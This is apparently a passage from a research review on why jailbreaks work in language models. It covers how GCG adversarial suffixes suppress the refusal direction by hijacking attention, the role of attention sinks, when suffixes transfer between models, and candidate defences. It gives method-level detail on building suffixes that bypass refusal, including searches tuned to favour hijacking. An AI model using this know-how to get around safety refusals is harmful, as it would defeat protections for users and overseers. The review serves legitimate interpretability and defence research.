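Much of the later work builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the residual stream at the template tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

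If a model's average activations were (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 0), and the first number would separate the two kinds of request. Arditi and colleagues calculated this difference for every layer and template position. The refusal direction is the difference that best controlled refusal on other requests.

They tested it by changing the residual stream while the models ran. To remove the direction, they deleted the part of every vector that points along r, which in the toy example sets the first number to zero. The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

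The researchers then measured what a suffix does to this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At the last token, they computed the cosine similarity between the residual stream x and the refusal direction:

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

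Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random suffixes did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed only one suffix on one small model.

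They also caution that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction can therefore be enough to control refusal even though others are involved.

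The model may also represent harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes earlier work that found harmfulness represented at the request's tokens and refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks weakened refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes strongly suppress the refusal direction. They note that an earlier study found hardly any change in the model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the studies measured different directions or different token positions. A suffix can't change the representation at the request's tokens, because it comes after them. The model may still represent the request as harmful there, while the template tokens no longer pick up enough of that information to produce a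 refusal.

### Blocking and copying the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues examined this route with far more suffixes. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B-it, a small open model from Google, using a single AdvBench request each time. They also kept suffixes from intermediate steps, for a total of 1,200 suffixes of 20 tokens each. They added every suffix to each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts, and graded the responses with a StrongREJECT classifier.

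Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the best worked on 20% to 60%. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so a suffix that scores around 2% may only work on requests very similar to the one it came from. Near-duplicates can't plausibly explain scores of 20% or more.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another, to find out where the suffixes act. The method sets a blocked token's relevance score to minus infinity, so its attention weight becomes zero and the remaining tokens share the attention. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the suffix's influence on one later part of the text at a time. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, but few failed when they blocked the suffix's direct influence on the response.

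The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the template tokens are the only route by which a suffix can affect the first token of the response. When that route is blocked in every layer, the model begins its response almost as if the suffix weren't there, so its usual refusal should return.

The runs in which the researchers supplied the beginning of the response are more informative. When it began with spaces, punctuation or "Sure", blocking the template tokens still stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. The researchers also tried a full affirmative opening, which for a harmless request would be "Sure, here is a poem about rain". For most suffixes, the block then made over 60% of the successful attacks fail, even though the rest of the response could still attend to the suffix directly. The template tokens must therefore carry something that keeps the model complying after it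 has agreed.

The reverse experiment used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests. They reran each failed prompt with its own suffix, but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the values for the first few tokens of the response raised the success rate slightly.

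This design also almost guarantees that the response starts with the same token as in the successful run, because copying every layer's attention outputs recreates that run's residual stream at the template tokens. But the model usually went on to comply, which the design doesn't guarantee, since the rest of the response could attend only to the failed suffix. Forcing just the first word of the successful response would show how much of this compliance comes from how the response starts.

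GCG suffixes do more than get the model to start with an affirmative opening. Even when that opening was supplied, the model complied more often if the request had a GCG suffix than if it had a row of exclamation marks. GCG's loss covers only the opening, so the search found suffixes with an effect that the loss doesn't measure.

### How much the suffix contributes

Blocking shows that the template tokens need information from the suffix, but not how much of it they receive. To measure this, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from each earlier token. A token's contribution yᵢ, added up over all heads, is its attention weight multiplied by a transformed version of its vector. The total output is Y = Σ yᵢ. The dominance of a group of tokens T in a given layer is

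D(T) = ⟨ Σ over i in T of yᵢ , Y ⟩ / ‖Y‖²

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. This is the group's share of the total, measured in the direction of the total. Suppose the request contributes (1, 2) and the suffix (5, −1). The total is (6, 1), and its squared length is 37. The request's dominance is (1 × 6 + 2 × 1) / 37, or about 0.22, and the suffix's is (5 × 6 − 1 × 1) / 37, or about 0.78. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1, but a group that pushes against the total has a negative share, so another group can score above 1.

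The researchers compared six kinds of suffix on 30 harmful requests, averaging over the upper half of the layers:

- random words or characters
- irrelevant prose, such as a fact about wombats
- style instructions, such as explaining the answer to a five-year-old
- forceful but harmless instructions, such as starting with a French greeting
- forceful instructions to agree and cooperate, which act as a handwritten jailbreak
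- 100 GCG suffixes

The GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, they accounted for nearly all of the attention output. The request's contribution shrank accordingly, and in one example began to fade in the early layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. The model can still answer the specific request because the tokens of its response can attend to the request directly. The dominance score doesn't measure this direct attention.

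GCG suffixes were also unusually dominant when the researchers added them to harmless requests, so their dominance doesn't depend on overcoming a refusal. Not every jailbreak needs this dominance either, since the handwritten instructions to cooperate had lower dominance scores.

A readable style instruction can change the form of a response without taking over the attention output, so GCG suffixes don't seem to act simply as unreadable style instructions. They could still carry a style, but that alone wouldn't explain why they dominate the attention output so strongly.

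### Why some suffixes work on more requests

Suffixes that dominate more also tend to work on more requests. For each of 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged dominance over several requests and compared the average with the suffix's universality. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma2-2B-it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The most universal suffixes all had exceptionally high dominance.

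A correlation of 0.55 means that dominance explains only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the pool of suffixes came from only 300 searches, so some of the 350 suffixes must come from the same search and are not independent. But the researchers found a similar correlation, 0.62, in layer 21 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

The correlation might arise because the model's internal state looks different whenever it is about to comply. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only prompts that the model had refused. More universal suffixes still had higher dominance, so the correlation does not depend on the model complying.

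They also changed the search to favour hijacking as well as an affirmative opening. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B-it and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rise on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 35.1% to 38.6%, was little more than the uncertainty of about three points in each figure. Compared with the correlation, the results for the first two models are better evidence that hijacking helps a suffix work on more requests.

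Finally, the researchers tried to prevent hijacking. They took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced each link's contribution to a tenth of its original size. This defence can be applied without knowing whether the message has a suffix or where the suffix starts. The table shows the results, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of an older model.

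| Model | GCG success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B-it | 60.0% → 9.3% | 56.7% → 55.7% | 65.6% → 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.0% → 16.3% | 57.5% → 56.9% | 35.2% → 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.0% → 23.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% |

The starting rate is 60% because, for each model, the researchers chose 1,500 prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. An ordinary sample of GCG suffixes would succeed much less often on Llama. The reductions are still large, and the small losses on the other tests show that ordinary work rarely depends on these strong links. Ben-Tov and colleagues had optimized the suffixes without the defence in place, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

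### Attention sinks

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but not whether that contribution pushes the model away from refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave that question to later work, and *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) partly answers it.

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention. They are a normal part of how language models work, and Yona and colleagues describe them as crucial for fluency. Punctuation and template tokens are often sinks. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that the tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks.

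The researchers raised the attack success rate by up to 276% by strengthening the influence of these sinks, and reduced it by up to 84% by weakening that influence. These changes are relative, so a 276% increase could take a success rate from 10% to about 38%, and an 84% reduction could take one from 50% to 8%. Both figures are the largest changes observed, so the typical effect was smaller.

The paper traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens cause changes along this direction that add up across layers, until the refusal signal in the residual stream is much weaker. The results held for several models and kinds of suffix attack. These findings extend what Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix and add an intervention on the sinks.

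A token can be an attention sink without having high dominance. Its contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its transformed vector, so a token can receive most of the attention and still contribute little if that vector is small. Measuring sink strength and dominance for the same suffixes would show whether the most dominant ones are also the strongest sinks.

If suffixes work by weakening the refusal signal, strengthening it should stop them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with a defence that adds the refusal direction back when a detector flags an attack. GCG suffixes succeeded on 41 of 100 prompts without the defence and 18 with it. The detector flagged all 100 attacks, so for the prompts that still succeeded, either the added signal was too weak or the suffixes also had another effect that it couldn't undo.

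The 41% undefended success rate depends on the judge. A second judge, which read the whole response, put it at 16%. With the same number of search steps, the same attack succeeded on 0% of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, so the researchers tested the defence on Mistral. An explanation of how suffixes work on Mistral may be of little use for understanding models on which these searches mostly fail.

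### What suffixes share with other jailbreaks

GCG suffixes may weaken the refusal signal in an unusual way, but other jailbreaks weaken it too. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used the vector from one type of jailbreak to stop others, and they also compared the vectors. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different types ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 on four older models. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful jailbreak that translated the request into Italian were much less similar to the rest.

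The jailbreak vectors share, in part, a move away from harmfulness. On three of the four models, all except MPT 7B, they pointed away from a harmfulness direction built by comparing harmful requests with harmless versions that kept most of the same words.

How much the harmfulness component matters depends on the model. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the full vectors left 2.3% of previously successful jailbreaks working, while subtracting the vectors with the harmfulness component removed left 48.0% working. On MPT 7B, the figures were 4.5% and 6.6%, so the jailbreaks on that model must share something other than harmfulness.

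The size of the drop in harmfulness also did not predict which jailbreaks worked best. One role-play jailbreak reduced harmfulness comparatively little on Qwen1.5 14B Chat but succeeded on about 96% of requests. *JailbreakScope*, which examined seven jailbreak strategies on five models, found that jailbreaks strengthen the components that favour agreement as well as suppressing those that produce refusals. This may explain the mismatch, since a prompt that strengthens the agreement components a lot may need to suppress the refusal components less.

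Averages over many prompts can hide differences between them. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method for finding the smallest set of internal changes that makes one particular jailbreak fail. LOCA compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refuses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

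LOCA estimates which internal change, at one token and along one direction, would bring the model's first output token closest to the one it gives for the plain request. It replaces the value at that token and direction with the value from the plain request, then recalculates the estimates and repeats. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of about six changes restored the first token of the refusal, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. On Gemma-3-27B, a newer and larger model, it took about nine changes in the later layers.

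The location of LOCA's changes fits the findings about suffixes. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message, but by the middle layers its changes had shifted towards the template tokens and punctuation. The prompts came from the 35 attack methods that Kirch and colleagues used, so most weren't GCG suffixes. The template tokens therefore matter for attacks other than GCG too.

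In one case, LOCA needed only two changes in a middle layer to undo a jailbreak that told Llama it was in "Developer Mode". One change, at a template token, strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a direction associated with harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the prompt worked partly by making the request resemble an ordinary coding question. This would count as exploiting a feature, because talk of developers tends to indicate coding.

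The last of five changes, in an early layer, fits the explanation less well. It strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which should have made a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that they misinterpreted the direction. They also judge success mainly by the first token, so some of the restored openings might not lead to full refusals. The prompt came from AutoDAN, an automatic method that starts from jailbreaks written by people, so a person may have written the meaningful part.

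### An orderly effect from an arbitrary string

These experiments show that suffixes have a causal and fairly regular effect. The refusal direction also fits the loose definition of a feature, because the model learned it and it changes the output consistently. But the regularity may come from how the model uses attention and produces refusals, so it doesn't show that the model represents any meaning in the suffix.

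Suppose a model is instructed to answer in German, but when someone adds a string of fragments to an English question, it answers in English. The string may work as an instruction to use English. Or it may take so much attention that the German instruction loses its influence, and the model defaults to the language of the question.

Asking the question in French would help distinguish these explanations. The model should still answer in English if the string works as an instruction to use English, but in French if the string only displaces the German instruction. Attention knockout and activation patching can't distinguish them, because under both explanations blocking attention to the string would bring back German, and copying the activations would carry the effect to another run.

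The evidence for displacement is fairly good for jailbreak suffixes. GCG suffixes reduce the request's contribution to almost nothing in some layers, and they dominate even when there is no refusal to prevent. Readable instructions also change responses, but they dominate much less. If displacement is the main cause, the search may only need to find tokens that attract attention from the right heads, and the tokens' usual meanings may be irrelevant.

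But displacing attention may not be enough to explain a suffix's effect. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that the sink tokens also cause changes along the refusal direction, so what they contribute could matter as well as how much attention they take. Even then, they could be working against refusal by accident.

A suffix could work by taking attention away from the request or by adding its own vectors. Each token's contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector, so researchers could try to separate the two effects by keeping the weights from a successful suffix and replacing its vectors with those of a neutral text of the same length. If the model still complied, taking attention away from the request would be enough. If it refused, the suffix's own vectors would matter, and researchers could then test whether readable phrases that produce similar vectors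 have the same effect.

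## What transfer to other requests and models shows

A suffix may weaken a model's refusal signal without meaning anything to that model. Researchers often test the suffix on another model that the search didn't use. If it works there too, its effect can't depend only on peculiarities of the first model.

Transfer to new requests on the same model is a weaker test than transfer to other models. Some GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it worked on a large share of harmful requests, but a quirk of that model could still explain every success.

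The argument from transfer between models assumes that the models are unlikely to share the same arbitrary weakness. Let f be the chance that a suffix transfers if it exploits a learned feature, and a the chance that it transfers if it exploits an arbitrary weakness. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, then after a successful transfer

P(feature | transfer) = f / (f + a)

With invented values of f = 0.6 and a = 0.05, which might hold for unrelated models, a successful transfer raises the probability of a feature from 50% to 92%. If the second model is closely related to the first, a might be 0.5, and the same success raises the probability only to 55%. A failed transfer between the unrelated models lowers it from 50% to 30%, which is far from ruling out a feature.

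### How independent two models are

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often related models share weaknesses. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 datasets, using three random seeds per dataset. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, shuffling the examples differently each time, to produce 150 models. They then recorded how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 published jailbreak prompts.

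They then correlated these rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models, and corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models built on one pretraining run are therefore nearly the same model for this purpose, so transfer between them is very weak evidence of a real feature. Models from separate runs are more independent, but even those trained on different data agreed on most prompts. All the models had the same safety data, and some prompts are harder to refuse than others.

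Chang and colleagues removed that common difficulty using 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 handwritten templates. After they subtracted each template's overall strength and each request's overall difficulty, the gap between the correlation within a pretraining run and the correlation across runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Which combinations of request and template work therefore depends heavily on the pretraining run.

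Some of this dependence looks arbitrary. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, data order and initial weights. These runs differed only in small numerical details of the computations and, in some comparisons, in hardware and software. Models from them still correlated at just 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The training data therefore can't explain why one of these runs is vulnerable to a prompt and another isn't.

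The main judge missed many refusals, but human labels for four of the models also showed lower agreement between separate runs. A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't optimize any suffixes against these models. Optimized suffixes might depend even more on a single run, since a search can fit them to that run's details.

### The 2023 claims

Zou and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, open chat models built on Llama, and tried them on commercial models whose weights they couldn't access. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports success rates of over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1. These rates rely on keyword matching and count a request as answered if any of several suffixes worked, whereas a single suffix reached 29.1% on GPT-4.

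The results still suggested that an attacker could find a suffix on a small open model and use it against almost any other model. But the models weren't fully independent. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the suffixes worked better on OpenAI's models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the claim on 13 open models from 2023 and early 2024. They ran GCG three times on each of three model combinations that Zou and colleagues had used, with 25 varied requests from AdvBench. They then tried the suffixes on the same 25 requests with every model, so that only the model changed. They measured how much the suffixes raised the attack success rate over the request alone, using Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, to identify successful attacks.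 They counted any decrease as zero, which can only raise the average.

Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those found on Vicuna alone transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. For all three combinations, the average increase was close to zero on six models (two versions each of Gemma, Llama-2-Chat and Starling). Prompts from two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as unreliably. AutoDAN is designed to produce fluent prompts, so unreadable text can't be the only reason for poor transfer.

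The two sets of findings are compatible. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original judge and search length, they got similar results for the four models both studies tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime. They attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of open models they tested.

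Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The version of Vicuna-7B in this study and Llama-2-7B-Chat share a pretrained model, yet suffixes found on Vicuna had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat. These two models were trained very differently after pretraining, whereas Chang and colleagues gave their related models the same safety training.

### Differences by type of safety training

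The six resistant models had all gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The developers of the other seven had relied on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

To examine this difference, Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on both kinds of model. After 100 search steps, the suffixes had raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models but had not changed it on Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling. One fine-tuned model, trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses, refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models. It was still much easier to attack than Llama-2-7B-Chat, so learning refusals from a model's responses evidently doesn't transfer that model's resistance to suffixes.

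Preference optimization may not be the reason some models resisted, though. In the only controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with each method, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the model was too small or had too little data for preference optimization to work well. The resistant models also differed from the others in their data, and some had been tested extensively by people trying to break them.

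Failed transfer is also hard to interpret when a suffix barely works on the model it was optimized on. Three suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a resistant model, raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. Two had no effect, so the third must have worked on just three of the 25 requests. When suffixes this weak fail on another model, the failure shows that the search was unsuccessful, not that the two models have different weaknesses. Even with more vulnerable models, most suffixes raised success by about 50 points or less on the model used in the search, so an increase of 20 points on another model is substantial.

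A suffix that worked on a fine-tuned model usually worked on new requests too. On four such models, suffixes raised success more on 25 unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 used in the search. They did almost as well on requests about hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not included. Many of the test requests were similar in length and style, so the suffixes might work less well on longer or more unusual ones.

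### What predicts transfer inside the model

Ball and colleagues looked for internal changes that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They used 100 harmful requests and four models: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes, and tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't generated for.

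They considered four quantities. Semantic similarity measures how close the new request is in meaning to the one used in the search. The other three rely on the refusal direction r. If x is the model's activation vector for the request alone and x′ the vector after adding the suffix, then

refusal alignment = x · r

suffix push = x · r − x′ · r

and the orthogonal shift is the length of the part of x′ − x that is perpendicular to r. Suppose r is (1, 0), x is (4, 1) and x′ is (1, 3). The request's refusal alignment is 4, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2.

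Semantic similarity between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in transfer. A suffix found with a request about one topic was only slightly more likely to work on related topics than on unrelated ones, which suggests that the suffix mostly affects how the model responds rather than what the model writes about.

The researchers then combined the other three quantities in a logistic regression, which estimates how each changes the odds of success while holding the others fixed. The regression also allowed for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger. The table gives the change in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation in each quantity. The last column covers suffixes found on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen.

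| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 3.2 to Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal alignment | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. One standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 on Llama 3.2 (a coefficient of 1.06) and by about 37 on Llama 2 (3.61). If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on some request, that increase would raise the chance to about 2.8% on Llama 3.2 and 27% on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift helped on some models and hurt on others. Together, the three quantities explained from 19% of the variation on Llama 3.2 to 69% on Qwen.

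These strong associations are less surprising than they look, because Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same request-suffix pairs whose success they were predicting. If the refusal direction controls refusal, a suffix that reduces the signal along it should also reduce refusals. The regression confirms this across a very large number of suffixes, but it doesn't explain why particular tokens produce a large push.

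The evidence on transfer between models is also much more limited. It comes from one pair of models, and only one direction produced enough successes to analyse. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. None of the three quantities significantly predicted transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2.

Ball and colleagues added two interventions to test whether the associations were causal. In one, they had Vicuna rephrase the harmful requests and found that versions with higher refusal alignment were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The correlation was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to less than 1% and about 3% of the variation. Rephrasing also changes other properties of a request, so even this small effect may not come from refusal alignment alone.

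In the other intervention, they changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. At the best of six settings, favouring push raised the average success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. These increases are sizeable relative to the very low starting rates. The second result is less certain because it rests on 53 successes instead of 29, with only 100 suffixes at each setting. The researchers also picked the best setting after seeing the results. Giving either goal too much weight made the suffixes less successful than ordinary ones.

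The interventions therefore modestly support the idea that pushing a model away from refusal helps a suffix work on more requests. Each intervention was done within a single model, so they don't test what makes a suffix work on a different model.

### Models with similar representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tests whether models that represent ordinary text in similar ways are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. It compares 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

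The similarity of two models is measured from their activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. Each prompt is paired with its 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and the similarity is the number of pairs the models share divided by the number that occur in either. For example, if a bread recipe's two nearest neighbours are a cake recipe and a soup recipe in one model, and the same cake recipe and a poem in the other, the models share one pair out of three, for a similarity of 1/3. The measure ignores the scale and orientation of the activations, so it can compare models of different sizes.

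Angell and colleagues then ran 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests and graded ten responses to each prompt. A jailbreak's average score on one model was a better predictor of whether it would succeed on another when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair had poor transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

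Similar models often come from the same developer and share training data, so this correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer. To test whether it does, the researchers made models more alike by training three "student" models, each on the answers a model from another family had given to harmless requests. Similarity rose in all three cases, most for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, although the student had seen none of that model's responses to harmful requests. Transfer also increased in a smaller test with GCG suffixes.

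Greater similarity is a plausible reason for the increase, but the training also included examples of the student refusing harmful requests, which could also explain it. If these examples made the student harder to jailbreak, only the more powerful jailbreaks would still count as strong on it, and those would probably work better on any model. Training another student on the same refusals, but with harmless answers from an unrelated model, would help separate the two explanations.

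Other results link transfer to what models have in common. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on fine-tuned versions of it. The predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even when the predictor was tested on a version fine-tuned on mathematics after training only on versions fine-tuned on other tasks. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses the responses of already tested models to predict how vulnerable an untested model is.

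Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, rather than quirks of individual models. The evidence supports this for jailbreaks that transfer, but a shared representation can still contain an arbitrary weakness. If a student model can pick up another model's vulnerabilities by training on its harmless answers, two models can have the same weakness because one learned it from the other, whether or not the weakness corresponds to anything meaningful.

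### Shared weaknesses without shared meaning

Two models can acquire the same arbitrary weakness in several ways. One may be a fine-tuned copy of the other, both may have learned from the same third model, or they may use the same tokenizer. If a token in a shared tokenizer is rare in both training sets, both models may have learned too little about it to process it normally, and a suffix containing it could disturb both. The effect would be repeatable, but it would not be evidence that either model had learned a useful pattern.

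Transfer is harder to interpret when two models share training data. They may have learned the same useful pattern from it, like the non-robust features that image classifiers share, or the same accidental regularity, like the link between "nobody" and contradiction in SNLI, and transfer alone can't distinguish the two.

Transfer is more convincing evidence of a real feature when the task requires information from the string, as with the unreadable texts that Duan and colleagues asked several models about. With a jailbreak suffix, two models could stop refusing for unrelated reasons. Researchers could check by deleting the suffix's tokens one at a time on both models. If the same deletions restored refusals on both, the models would probably be responding to the same part of the string.

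Some newer results fit the view that GCG suffixes mostly transfer between related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes found on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. These were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, so they may not have had to overcome a refusal. The suffixes succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes optimized on several tasks at once.

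The Qwen3 models share a tokenizer, and their developers trained the smaller ones partly on outputs from the larger ones. Success within this family could therefore come from either a common feature or an inherited quirk. The low rates on the other models are also hard to interpret, because commercial systems may include filters that stop a suffix before it reaches the model. These targets all date from 2025, and the flagship models of 2026 may respond differently.

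A string that fails to transfer may still work on its own model, and it may still be meaningful. Nakkiran's perturbations reliably fooled one image classifier but almost never fooled another. The instruction "réponds en français" will fail on a model that never learned French, even though it has an ordinary meaning for one that did.

Even readable jailbreaks often fail to transfer. Chang and colleagues identified prompts that a model failed to refuse at least nine times out of ten. Only 60.9% of these met the same standard on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. The figure was 75.0% for a second model from the same run, so part of the loss comes from the strict cutoff and from sampling. But the best of the 91 handwritten templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. If the success of readable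 templates depends this much on the pretraining run, an unreadable suffix that fails on a second model may be no more arbitrary than they are.
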